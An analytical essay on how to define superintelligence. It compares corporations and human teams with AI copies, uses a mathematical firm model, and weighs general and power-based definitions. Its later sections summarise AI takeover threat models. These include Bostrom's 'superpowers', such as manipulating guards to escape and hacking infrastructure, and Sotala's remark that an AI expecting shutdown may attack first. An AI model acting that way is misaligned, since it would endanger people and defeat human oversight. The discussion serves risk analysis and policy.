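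*Are corporations superintelligent?*, an article from the AI safety site AISafety.info, makes the same point about science, arguing that Einstein invented general relativity but ten thousand average physicists probably could not have. This is plausible, though nobody can test it. It also understates what Einstein owed to other people, since the theory relies on geometry that Bernhard Riemann and others had worked out decades before. Deep ideas can build on the work of many people over time, even when no group of them could produce those ideas in a meeting.

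Most of the studies that AI Impacts surveyed found an advantage for groups. In a 1932 study by Shaw, groups of four did much better than individuals on reasoning problems that at least someone could solve. Nobody solved the last two problems, although group members caught one another's mistakes. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups beat individuals at a version of twenty questions, though groups of four did no better than pairs. But results from groups of two or four people are weak evidence about corporations, and beating a typical individual is much easier than beating the best one.

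In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles uses a simple model to estimate how much a group gains by choosing the best of its members' ideas. The quality of each person's idea follows a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Miles reports that the best idea averages about 125 with a hundred people and 135 with a thousand. Those figures are too low and would fit a standard deviation of about 10. With 20, the averages are about 150 and 165. His conclusion still holds, because the gains shrink quickly as the group grows. Asking all 8.2 billion people alive would raise the average only to about 228, if the normal curve held that far out.

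Miles accepts that a team of a thousand would be superintelligent in one sense, since even its worst ideas would be better than nearly anything an individual comes up with. But it would never have an idea that no human could have. He also thinks the model overstates what real companies can do, because people tend to have the same ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. A company playing Go, for example, would almost certainly have rejected AlphaGo's 37th move in one game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. A commentator took the move for a mistake, but it turned out to be more or less the winning move.

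A company can get around this limit when it can test ideas cheaply. It can see in a trial that patients recover, even if it doesn't understand why the drug works. For a rocket, as Miles points out, waiting to see whether it explodes is an expensive test, and judging the blueprints takes much the same skill as drawing them.

Companies fall short more clearly on speed. Miles separates throughput, which is how much work a system completes in a given time, from latency, which is how long it takes to complete one piece. A thousand people can add up a very long list of numbers far faster than one person can, so companies can have superhuman throughput. But a company is made up of people, so it cannot react faster than they do, and it usually reacts more slowly. Miles thinks this is a large part of why governments can control companies.

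Arbital adds that corporations fail its test of whether a human can find a better plan than the system's own. A commenter on AI Impacts' article offers as evidence that a company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that outsiders may have recognised for years. The person who replied agrees that corporations fall short but argues that efficiency is relative. A market may beat every company in it and still be worse than some future machine, so an institution is not unintelligent just because the best available critic can outdo it.

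Whether a large firm that consists only of people is a superintelligence depends on the definition as follows.

| Definition | Does the firm qualify? |
|---|---|
| Weyl: capabilities that people do not have on their own | Yes, and so do much smaller groups |
| OpenAI, 2023: expert skill in most domains and the output of one of the largest corporations | The largest firms pass on output, but they do not have expert skill in most domains |
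| Bostrom, 1998: much smarter than the best brains in practically every field | No, because Bostrom excludes companies |
| Bostrom, 2014: greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest | No existing firm does, but a far more capable one could |
| Arbital: strongly superhuman or optimal in every domain | No, because at Go or chess it is only about as good as its best player |
| Genewein and colleagues: outperforms tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time | No, because it would have to beat an idealised group of similar size ten times as fast |

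So Weyl is right if a group qualifies as superintelligent by doing something no member can do alone, but his critics are right if the definition requires superiority in nearly every domain. Compared with a single engineer, Boeing could fairly be called "superintelligent at designing airliners".

The answers in the table may change for firms that use AI. *Intelligence explosion in organizations* counts an organisation's information technology as part of the organisation, while Miles assumes that companies use no AI, because otherwise the comparison becomes circular. A firm that ran a million copies of a fast and original AI system could have the speed and depth that its employees lack. It might meet any of these definitions except Bostrom's from 1998, but mostly because of the AI.

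## How a team of humans can outperform an AI that outscores each member

A company can beat its best employee partly because its employees are good at different things. Copies of one AI model all have the same strengths and weaknesses, so an AI might outscore every member of a human team and still do worse than the team. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes a mathematical model of firms in which this happens. The paper is about when AI will transform the economy, and its numbers are meant as illustrations, not forecasts. The model also helps define superintelligence, because it separates how good agents are at tasks from how well they work together.

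### Skills, coordination and size

Every person and AI in the model has a capability profile, with one number for each kind of work and one for coordination. The paper's main example has two kinds of work, coding and writing. Six coders score 9 in coding and 1 in writing, and six writers score the reverse. All twelve score 3/4 in coordination.

A firm's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills. If they average *a* at coding and *b* at writing, then

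L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a firm that is bad at one kind of work does badly overall. A coder or a writer alone scores 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A team of three coders and three writers averages 5 at each skill, so it scores 5.

Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence". The gain depends on the type of mean used. With an ordinary average, a lone coder would already score 5 and gain nothing from working with a writer. The harmonic mean seems about right for an airliner, which is useless if its software fails, however good its wings are. It would be wrong for a pub quiz, where a team that knows nothing about sport can make up for it by knowing everything about history.

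Output per worker also depends on the number of workers, *m*, and their average coordination, *c*:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor combines the benefit of building on colleagues' work with the effort of keeping track of them. When *c* is below 1, the effort outweighs the benefit, and this factor shrinks as the firm grows. Output per worker therefore rises to a peak at a size of 1.75/(1−c) − 1 and then falls.

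For the coders and writers, output per worker peaks at six people. At that size the last two factors multiply to about 2.76, so six coders make 5.0 each and a balanced team makes 13.8 each. Better skills raise output at every size without changing the best size, while better coordination makes larger firms worthwhile. If *c* is above 1, output per worker always rises with firm size. The paper calls such agents "supercooperative" and describes its formula as a little ad hoc.

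The example also includes two coordinators, who have a skill of 1 at both tasks but a coordination of 0.97. They would rank last on any test of individuals, and each would produce about 2.3 working alone. But adding one coordinator to each team of six raises the two teams' combined output from 165 to 182, a gain of about 8 per coordinator.

### Two AIs against the same team

Suppose an AI has a skill of 4 at both tasks, coordinates as well as the specialists, and works in groups of six copies. Its competence alone is 4, more than twice any person's. Six copies together still have a competence of 4, because their skills are identical. They make 11.0 each, less than the balanced team's 13.8.

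An AI with a skill of 6 at both tasks makes 16.5 per copy and beats the team, even though every coder is better than the AI at coding and every writer is better than it at writing.

So beating individuals can be easier or harder than beating the team, depending on how we compare them. An AI needs a competence above 1.8 to get a better overall score than every person, above 5 to beat the team, and above 9 on both tasks to beat the best person at each. This order holds as long as the AI coordinates as well as the people do.

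An AI that coordinates badly can lose to the team even if it outdoes every specialist at the specialist's own job. With a skill of 10 at both tasks and a coordination of 0.1, such an AI makes only 12.9 working alone and 7.8 per copy in a group of six, so it loses to the team either way. Beating the best person at every task is therefore not enough to beat the team, nor is it necessary, since an AI can beat the team without beating the best person at any task.

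| AI's coding, writing and coordination | Output per copy at best size | Better overall score than every person? | Beats the team's 13.8? | Beats the best person at each task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 0.75 | 11.0 | Yes | No | No |
| 6, 6, 0.75 | 16.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10, 10, 0.1 | 12.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10, 10, 0.98 | 51.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These comparisons are per worker, which favours the humans, since there are only twelve specialists, who can't be copied. Three groups of six copies of the weakest AI in the table make 198 in total, against 165 for the two human teams. Whether the AI counts as beating the humans depends on how many copies the definition allows.

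Like OpenAI's comparison with a corporation, the model also measures only quantity. Enough mediocre groups will therefore always overtake one excellent group in the model, even on an open mathematical problem, where a thousand poor attempts may be worth nothing.

A small improvement in coordination can erase the team's advantage. The AI with a skill of 4 at both tasks would catch up with the team if its coordination rose from 0.75 to about 0.85, which would also raise its best group size to about eleven copies. In a version of the example where people can earn as much outside these firms as it costs to run a copy, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at almost exactly this point. A benchmark that tests one copy at a time would show no improvement in the AI.

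### What changes when people do only what they are best at

The win for the AI with a skill of 6 depends on the assumption that everyone on the team does some of everything. The model averages the members' skills, so the coders' bad writing lowers the team's writing skill. Real firms mostly assign the coding to coders and the writing to writers.

Imas and colleagues also describe a version in which the firm gives each worker the most suitable tasks. In the example, half the team would spend all its time coding with a skill of 9 and the other half would do the same for writing, so the team's competence would be 4.5 per member at each task. A group of AI copies would also have to split its time between the two tasks, so an AI with a skill of 6 would get only 3 at each. At size six, the AI group would produce 8.3 per copy, compared with the team's 12.4 per member. To tie, the AI would need a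 skill of 9 at both tasks, the same as the best specialists.

With equal coordination, beating this team is the same test as beating the best person at each task. The choice between the two versions therefore matters to anyone who wants to set a different bar for institutions than for individuals.

Most real work probably falls between these two versions. A technical writer who understands no code will write a bad manual, however good the prose, so people's weaknesses do some damage even when they stick to their specialities. But a weakness does no damage when someone else handles that work, as when Boeing has lawyers rather than aerodynamicists draft its contracts. The averaging version seems to suit work in which everyone has to understand the whole project better, and the other version work that can be divided into separate specialities.

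Both versions also treat the AI as copies of a single model. A company could instead combine a model that excels at coding with another that excels at writing, and get the same benefit that a human team gets from combining different skills.

### The four regimes and two definitions of ASI

The example sorts AI systems into four regimes. "Average" means the average of the fourteen people, each working alone.

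| Regime | Task skills | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the average competence of 1.69, but not above the best human on every task | At least the average of 0.78, but below 1 |
| Supercompetent AI | Above 9 at both tasks | At most 1 |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best human on every task | Above 1 |
| ASI | Above 9 at both tasks | Above 1 |

Which of these regimes an AI falls into does not determine whether it beats human teams. The AI with a skill of 6 and a coordination of 0.75 falls just short of minimal AGI because its coordination is slightly below average, but it produces more per worker than any team the fourteen people could form. A supercooperative AI can also beat human teams while being unimpressive at everything else. One with a competence of 1.69 and a coordination of 1.05 would produce more per worker than the best human team once about 1,150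 copies worked together.

Later in the paper, Imas and colleagues define the regimes more generally, using the set of average profiles that a firm can reach by hiring people in different proportions. For example, a firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in coding and 5 in writing, and adding coordinators lowers those averages but raises coordination. On a graph with three axes, the reachable profiles form a triangle with the three types of people at its corners. An AI is superintelligent if it exceeds every profile in the triangle. A coordination of 1 is not part of this definition.

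That requirement amounts to beating the best individual in every dimension. An average can never be higher than the largest number in it, so an AI that codes better than the best coder also exceeds the average coding skill of any team. Conversely, a firm can hire only coders and reach an average of 9, so an AI that exceeds every reachable profile must code better than 9. The same holds for writing and coordination. In the example, the AI needs more than 9 at both tasks and a coordination above 0.97.

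This definition of ASI is like the decathlon against ten world record holders, with coordination as an extra event. An AI that met it would beat any human team in the model, but the definition is much stricter than necessary. In the averaging version, a skill just above 5 with a coordination of 0.75 is enough to beat any human team.

The last AI in the earlier table, with a coordination of 0.98, is superintelligent under the general definition but only supercompetent in the example. In groups of 86 or 87 copies, it would make nearly four times as much per worker as the best human team. It doesn't count as superintelligent in the example because larger groups would do worse. The requirement that an AI have no best group size matters for the economy, since such an AI could take over a whole market with one giant firm. But the requirement seems unnecessary for deciding whether an AI is far more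 capable than people.

The two sets of definitions also differ on minimal AGI. The general version requires a minimal AGI's profile to be in the set of reachable profiles. The paper's own example of a minimal AGI has a competence of 1.69 and a coordination of 0.78, but a human firm with the same average skills at both tasks would have a coordination of 0.93. The example is therefore outside the set and does not meet the general definition.

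### Whether human groups have an ability of their own

The model treats coordination as an ability separate from skill at the tasks. The best-known evidence for something like this in people is a 2010 study by Anita Woolley and her colleagues of 699 people in groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, negotiated over limited resources and played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, just as individuals do on cognitive tests. AI Impacts reports that how well a group did across tasks depended more on how well its members coordinated than on their average intelligence or that of the smartest member.

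Other psychologists have challenged this. Bates and Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and reported in 2017 that individual IQ explained around 80% of the differences between groups. In 2021, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies with more than 1,300 groups and again found a general group ability, which the way a group worked together predicted better than its members' skills did. The larger sample makes it hard to dismiss the idea of a general group ability, but how much individual intelligence contributes is still disputed.

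AI Impacts describes a 2015 study by McHaney and colleagues that fits the model well. Groups that had worked together before detected deception better than newly formed ones. But like the older experiments, these studies cover only small groups, so they cannot show how quickly output per worker falls as firms grow.

In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page used a simulation to study whether variety can matter more than ability. Their simulated problem solvers searched for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 random values. Each solver had its own set of step lengths for moving around the ring, and stopped when none of its steps led to a higher number. In a group, the next solver carried on from that point. Groups chosen at random did better on average than groups of the solvers that had scored best alone. The best solvers used similar steps, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

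Hong and Page also proved a theorem to this effect. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem is trivial, because its assumptions ensure that a large and varied enough group always finds the best answer, while a single solver sometimes fails. She also said the simulation did not show that diversity beats ability. The philosopher Patrick Grim and colleagues later found that groups of the best solvers could win when the values on the ring were less random, so that skill at one problem carried over to similar ones.

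The result illustrates a weakness that copies of one AI model might share, though the critics are right that it does not show that random groups generally beat experts. If a solver always responds to a situation in the same way, ten copies of it get no further than one. A language model can give different answers to the same question, but its copies may still share blind spots.

Kasparov's 1999 game against internet users tested a group on a single skill. More than 50,000 people took part by voting, and the game lasted 62 moves over four months. Most of the voters would have lost to Kasparov quickly on their own. They held out that long largely because they followed good analysis, especially that of Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American player.

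The averaging formula would badly underestimate the crowd in this game, because it would assign the crowd the chess skill of its average member. A group that can recognise good ideas plays much closer to the level of its best members. The crowd still lost. Chess offered no separate job at which its members could outdo Kasparov, as writers can outdo coders at writing.

### Whether AI agents work well together

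Imas and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that AI agents have so far coordinated rather badly, though they also give good reasons to expect copies of a model to coordinate better than people. Copies represent information in the same way, can hand over all of their unfinished work, and can pursue the same goal without worrying about their careers.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined 1,642 records of language models working in teams, using seven popular software frameworks. The teams failed on between 41% and 86.7% of tasks, depending on the framework. Imas and colleagues blame these failures on poor coordination, but the failure rates alone don't establish this. A team may fail because a task is hard, so we would need to know how often a single agent fails at the same tasks. The frameworks were also tested on different benchmarks, and the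 models were of the GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 generations, far weaker than those of late 2026.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews several other studies that compare teams with single agents. In one, by Xu and colleagues, single agents with the same tools and information often matched or beat teams at much lower cost. The review also describes a study of cooperative games in which the agents were competitive when the players had clear common knowledge, but struggled when they had to work out what their partners knew or intended.

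Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the most carefully controlled comparison of single AI agents with teams of agents in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models on six benchmarks, alone or in one of four kinds of team, for 260 combinations in all. Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget.

The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a single agent scored 0.35 out of 1 on average, while teams with one agent in charge scored 0.63, an improvement of 81%. Agents in a team could look into different parts of a question at the same time. On planning tasks based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To craft a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to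 another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed to be done separately.

Teams also tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. If that pattern held for better models, teams would become less useful as AI improved. But it may not hold, because the measurements behind it explain only about 37% of the variation in results, and better models may also coordinate better.

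Imas and colleagues cite this study for the claim that uncoordinated agents amplify errors up to 17.2 times. That figure is an estimate of the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not of the increase in wrong answers. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

The equal budget makes this a good test of whether coordination is worth the resources it uses, though it gives little evidence of what a laboratory could achieve by running more agents, which most definitions of superintelligence would allow.

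The philosopher Toby Ord found in September 2026 that four agents needed about twice as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) as one agent to do equally well, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475*. Because the four worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time. With ten times as many agents, a group did as well as one agent with only three to five times as many tokens.

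Ord describes the gain from adding agents with an exponent between 0.48 and 0.68, where 1 would mean that no efficiency is lost. If the pattern continued, a thousand agents would do about as well as one agent with 28 to 110 times the tokens. An AI might then need far more copies than a head count suggests to outperform tens of thousands of experts, although adding experts would also bring diminishing returns.

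Imas and colleagues read the exponent as a measure of AI coordination. At the top of Ord's range for the exponent, the AI with a skill of 6 in their example would make 14.6 per copy and beat the team. At the bottom, it would make 10.9 and lose. The example doesn't show which side would win in the real world, because the human coordination of 0.75 is only an assumption. Imas and colleagues also warn that the exponent leaves out the value of finishing sooner. A definition that requires an AI to beat human groups in less time would have to count that value.

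Evidence from the largest groups of agents is mostly anecdotal. By 2026, laboratories were running thousands of agents at once on open mathematical problems. According to Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researchers find that agents trained together easily fall into working separately instead of dividing up the job. Noam Brown, one of those researchers, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to single agents' ability to work for a long time.

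Commentators disagree about how much this will improve. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large groups of agents will make AI dramatically more capable. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, is more optimistic. He teaches management and had expected that people would have to design teams of agents much as they design companies, but by October 2026 he had concluded that AI could learn to organise the work itself. Both could be right, since agents that organise themselves may still waste a lot of effort as their numbers grow.

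Imas and colleagues recommend testing how an AI's output grows with the number of identical copies when each copy has a fixed amount of computing power. If testers also measured how output grows with the size of a human team, they could find the group size, if any, at which the AI overtakes the humans.

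## Choosing which abilities count: all cognitive tasks, or those that confer power

The firms in Imas and colleagues' example do only coding and writing, so nobody has to decide which abilities count. Defining superintelligence in practice means choosing from thousands of kinds of task, and there are two main types of definition. General definitions include all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Strategic definitions include only the abilities that let a system gain or keep power over others, such as hacking, persuasion and weapons research. A machine that could take control of the world's banks but couldn't diagnose measles might meet a strategic definition but would not meet a general one.

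### The Legg-Hutter measure

The best-known attempt to put general intelligence into a formula comes from Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they start from the idea that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then define an agent's universal intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

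- *π* is the agent, which can be a program, a person or anything else that chooses its next action in the light of what has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game of chess or a number puzzle. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, a number that tells the agent how well it is doing.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
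- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment.
- *K(μ)* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference" computer.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 30 bits has a weight of about a billionth. Perfect play in the 30-bit environment therefore adds only about as much to the score as earning a millionth of the available reward in the 10-bit one.

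An agent needs to do well in simple environments to get a high score. One of Legg and Hutter's examples rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last. Deep Blue would fail in this environment and in nearly every other. It plays chess brilliantly, but that adds very little to its score because chess takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue is less intelligent than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

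They need some weighting because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. They give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests reward this preference too. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58 as the next number.

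In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) approve of judging decisions across many environments but reject weights that favor simpler ones. They know of no serious reason to think simpler environments are more likely than complex ones, and point out that both exist throughout nature. This is a fair objection to Occam's razor as a claim about the world. But if the weights have a finite total, most environments must get almost no weight, so a different rule would only change which environments those are.

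According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex. The cutoff of 100 bits may be too low, because the number of environments roughly doubles with each extra bit, which offsets much of the fall in each one's weight. Still, the weights add up to no more than 1, so environments above some level of complexity must together count for very little.

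Nobody can calculate the exact score, because it depends on finding the shortest program that describes each environment. That would mean ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever without producing an answer. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that this is the halting problem, which no general method can solve because none can tell which programs will stop. A tester could instead estimate the score from a sample of environments, or use a measure of complexity that also counts running time. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a practical test. For example, mathematicians have a precise definition of a random sequence, though no set of tests can prove that a sequence meets it.

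The choice of reference computer is a bigger problem. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an unsuitable choice can reverse the ranking, although Legg and Hutter had expected that switching from one simple reference computer to another would matter little for highly intelligent machines. For any rule that a program can follow, such as always pressing the left button, Leike and Hutter construct a reference computer that gives enormous weight to one environment. This environment works normally while an agent obeys the rule but gives it no more rewards once it breaks the rule. An agent that always presses the left button then gets close to the highest possible score, while Hutter's own theoretical agent AIXI, which gets the highest score of all on the original reference computer, can come close to the lowest. Nobody would choose such a computer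 in practice, but researchers have not found a principled way to choose the right one.

The main difficulty with using the formula to define superintelligence is that nothing in it refers to people. An environment counts because it is easy to describe, whether or not anyone cares about it, so an endless supply of trivial number games may outweigh the treatment of cancer. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a human would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. If a human would not, a machine could score far above the human level on this measure and be of little use to anyone.

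Genewein and colleagues use the measure only loosely, to support their view that intelligence lies on a continuum with AIXI at the far end. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could count only tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. Counting only those tasks would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI and bring back Bostrom's problem of deciding what is "of interest". *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that both versions assume a single scale can cover all environments.

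### Predicting and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a less technical idea of general intelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide it into "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world" (quoted in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*). Steering means bringing about the outcomes one is aiming for.

Prediction and steering need different tests. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, explains that minds that are very good at prediction will mostly agree, because there is only one reality to predict, while minds that are very good at steering may aim for completely different outcomes. A tester can therefore score predictions against what happens, but can judge steering only relative to a goal. The Legg-Hutter measure sets that goal through rewards given by the environment.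 A real system with its own goals might be very good at steering towards them but do badly on a test that rewards different ones.

The book calls an AI superintelligent once it exceeds every human at almost every mental task. The website's *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* sets a much higher threshold, at which people, alone or in real-world groups, are "completely unable to compete" with a superintelligence in "any practically important domain". The words "practically important" move this definition towards the strategic kind, because they can leave out abilities, such as writing poetry, that don't help win a conflict.

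Reason's reviewer objects that the book builds its conclusion, that superintelligence would kill everyone, into its definition of intelligence. The objection is partly right, because if intelligence includes success at steering the world, a vastly superior intelligence will get its way almost by definition, whether or not anyone has shown that it would have the money, machinery or opportunity. But the definition does not imply that the machine would want anything harmful to people, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue for that separately.

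Bostrom's 2014 book has a different weakness. It uses "intelligence" to mean sometimes the ability to do the cognitive tasks that people can do, sometimes a single quantity that can grow, and sometimes skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Critics object that Bostrom's argument needs different meanings at different steps. A machine that outdid people at every cognitive task would, by definition, also outdo them at building AI. But when Bostrom argues that its intelligence would then grow faster and faster, he treats intelligence as one quantity, whereas human abilities may be a bundle of skills that each need to be improved separately. Skill at planning also would not guarantee skill at persuasion or hacking.

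The objection does not rule out an intelligence explosion, since several skills could improve at once. But it shows that "more intelligent than humans" can mean very different things within the same argument. A definition avoids this problem by listing the abilities it counts.

### The case for specialised systems

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that generality is the wrong goal. They say human intelligence seems general to us only because we cannot perceive what we are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen is probably the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program.

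Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, the brain is extremely general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both seem right, since Hassabis is describing what a brain could do without these limits, while his critics are describing what it can do within a lifetime.

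Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method works best for every problem. This is weak evidence against the Legg-Hutter measure, because the theorem treats all problems as equally likely. The measure gives more weight to simple ones, so some agents do score higher than others. Their practical argument is stronger. A system with limited resources can usually do better at one job if it does not use them on unrelated ones, so an AI that predicts protein shapes, for example, does not also need to be able to fold laundry.

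But breadth can also help, because skills learned on one task may carry over to another. General-purpose models have become good at very specialised work. Genewein and colleagues list results from today's frontier models, ranging from a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing to the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. Although they praise specialisation, their definition covers at least as many tasks as Bostrom's. It is more lenient only in letting the system learn each task when the need arises. They also leave "useful" undefined and set no maximum learning time, so a system that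 took fifty years to master surgery could still qualify.

### Superpowers and strategic advantage

In his book, Bostrom also takes a strategic approach, listing six tasks that could give a machine power if it excelled at them. He calls sufficient skill at any of them a "superpower".

| Superpower | What it would let a system do |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
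| Strategizing | Reach distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruit human supporters, or persuade its guards to let it out |
| Hacking | Take over computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Invent weapons, surveillance systems and other powerful technology |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

A full superintelligence would have all six abilities. Bostrom is unsure whether a machine could have some of them for long without acquiring the rest, since a system good enough at improving itself could add whatever it lacked. But he can imagine an engineering AI that excels at technology research and has no other skills.

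Economic productivity alone makes the list fairly broad, since it covers a great deal of ordinary work, from accounting to medicine. Most of the work the list leaves out, such as writing poetry that few people read, brings little money or influence.

The superpowers matter to Bostrom because they could lead to a *decisive strategic advantage*, which he defines as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, argued in 2018 that this threshold is higher than it needs to be if the aim is to prevent catastrophe. He proposed the term *major strategic advantage* for a level of advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning serious harm on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. A system could cause that much harm without being able to defeat every army or govern the survivors. A single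 ability, such as designing a pathogen or disabling power grids, might be enough.

Sotala adds that the ability a system needs depends on its circumstances. A society with fragile infrastructure is easier to harm, and a machine that expects people to shut it down may attack before it is confident of winning. These are good reasons for a safety regulator to use the lower bar, but that bar is a poor definition of superintelligence because a small group of people with the right virus could also kill ten million.

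### Superintelligent services without a superintelligent agent

Bostrom's scenarios mostly involve one machine pursuing its own goals. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that AI could reach a superintelligent level without such a machine. He expected companies to develop a growing range of AI services, each of which would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop. One service would develop new ones. Together they could eventually do anything a superintelligent agent could, and could also speed up AI research, but none of them would need long-term goals.

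Whether Drexler's services amount to a superintelligence depends on what a definition counts as one system. Genewein and colleagues' definition could include them, since it allows an ASI to consist of millions of copies. Genewein and colleagues also describe one possible ASI society as a shifting market of very different specialist and generalist systems. Bostrom's 1998 definition requires "an intellect", which a collection of services may not be. Under the strategic approach, the services could still give a decisive advantage, but to whoever directs them rather than to the services themselves.

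Drexler may have underestimated how much people want agents. Approving every step of a long project takes a lot of time, so customers have a reason to hand the whole project to an AI. A program that picks the services, checks their results and keeps going for months would behave much like an agent, even if every service it used was bounded. But Drexler's main point about definitions still holds. A regulator who waits for a single all-round machine may overlook a collection of services with the same abilities.

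### Thresholds for single abilities in safety frameworks

AI companies mostly take the strategic approach in their safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities the companies test for and the precautions each one triggers. All three 2025 documents below set a threshold for automated AI research, the nearest equivalent to Bostrom's intelligence amplification.

- Google DeepMind's framework has a level for AI that can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers who focus on improving AI, at about the same total cost.
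- OpenAI's highest level requires either a superhuman AI research agent or a sustained fivefold speed-up, with a generation of model improvement taking a fifth of the time it took in 2024.
- Anthropic's higher level requires AI to speed up progress dramatically, so that one year brings as much growth in effective computing power as two average years between 2018 and 2024.

Google DeepMind's threshold compares the AI with a group of people and specifies some of the conditions, including cost. Anthropic's threshold and half of OpenAI's instead measure an outcome, faster research progress. An AI could meet such a threshold by making research much faster overall, even if it is worse than people at some parts of it. But progress can also speed up because a company buys more chips, and it takes months to establish that it has sped up at all.

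The three frameworks also cover hacking and biological or chemical weapons. These thresholds often depend on how much an AI would help someone with little training, so a model can cross one while knowing less than an experienced virologist and without being superhuman at anything. The frameworks cover Bostrom's other superpowers unevenly. Google DeepMind set a threshold for harmful manipulation in 2025, the same year that OpenAI dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks. None of the three companies set a threshold for economic productivity.

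### Three invented systems

Suppose that three systems exist, each superhuman by a wide margin at whatever it is good at.

- The *hacker* is superhuman at AI research and at breaking into computers, works quickly and cheaply, and is worse than most adults at everything else.
- The *short-term system* is superhuman at everything except long-term planning. It loses track of any goal that takes more than about a week.
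- The *slow system* does better work than anyone at everything, but it takes a month and $10 million of computing to do what an expert does in a day.

| Definition | Hacker | Short-term system | Slow system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues' Level 5 | No | Yes | Yes, if cost and time don't count |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No | Yes, if planning is only one domain among many | Yes, if cost and time don't count |
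| Genewein and colleagues | No | Probably not, because the human groups have ten years | No, because it is too slow |
| Goldfeder and colleagues' SAI | Only if the AI systems it builds count as part of it | Only if it can learn to plan | Unclear, because they set no minimum speed |
| Bostrom's superpowers | Two of the six | At most five | Perhaps technology research |
| Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research | Yes | Probably not, because research needs long-term plans | No, because it costs too much |

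A general definition can miss a system like the hacker. A forecaster who uses one might correctly predict superintelligence for 2035 but not mention that the hacker will arrive in 2029 and start building its successors. A law that applied only to general superintelligence would not cover the hacker, even though the hacker could start Good's intelligence explosion and might be the last system that people could still stop.

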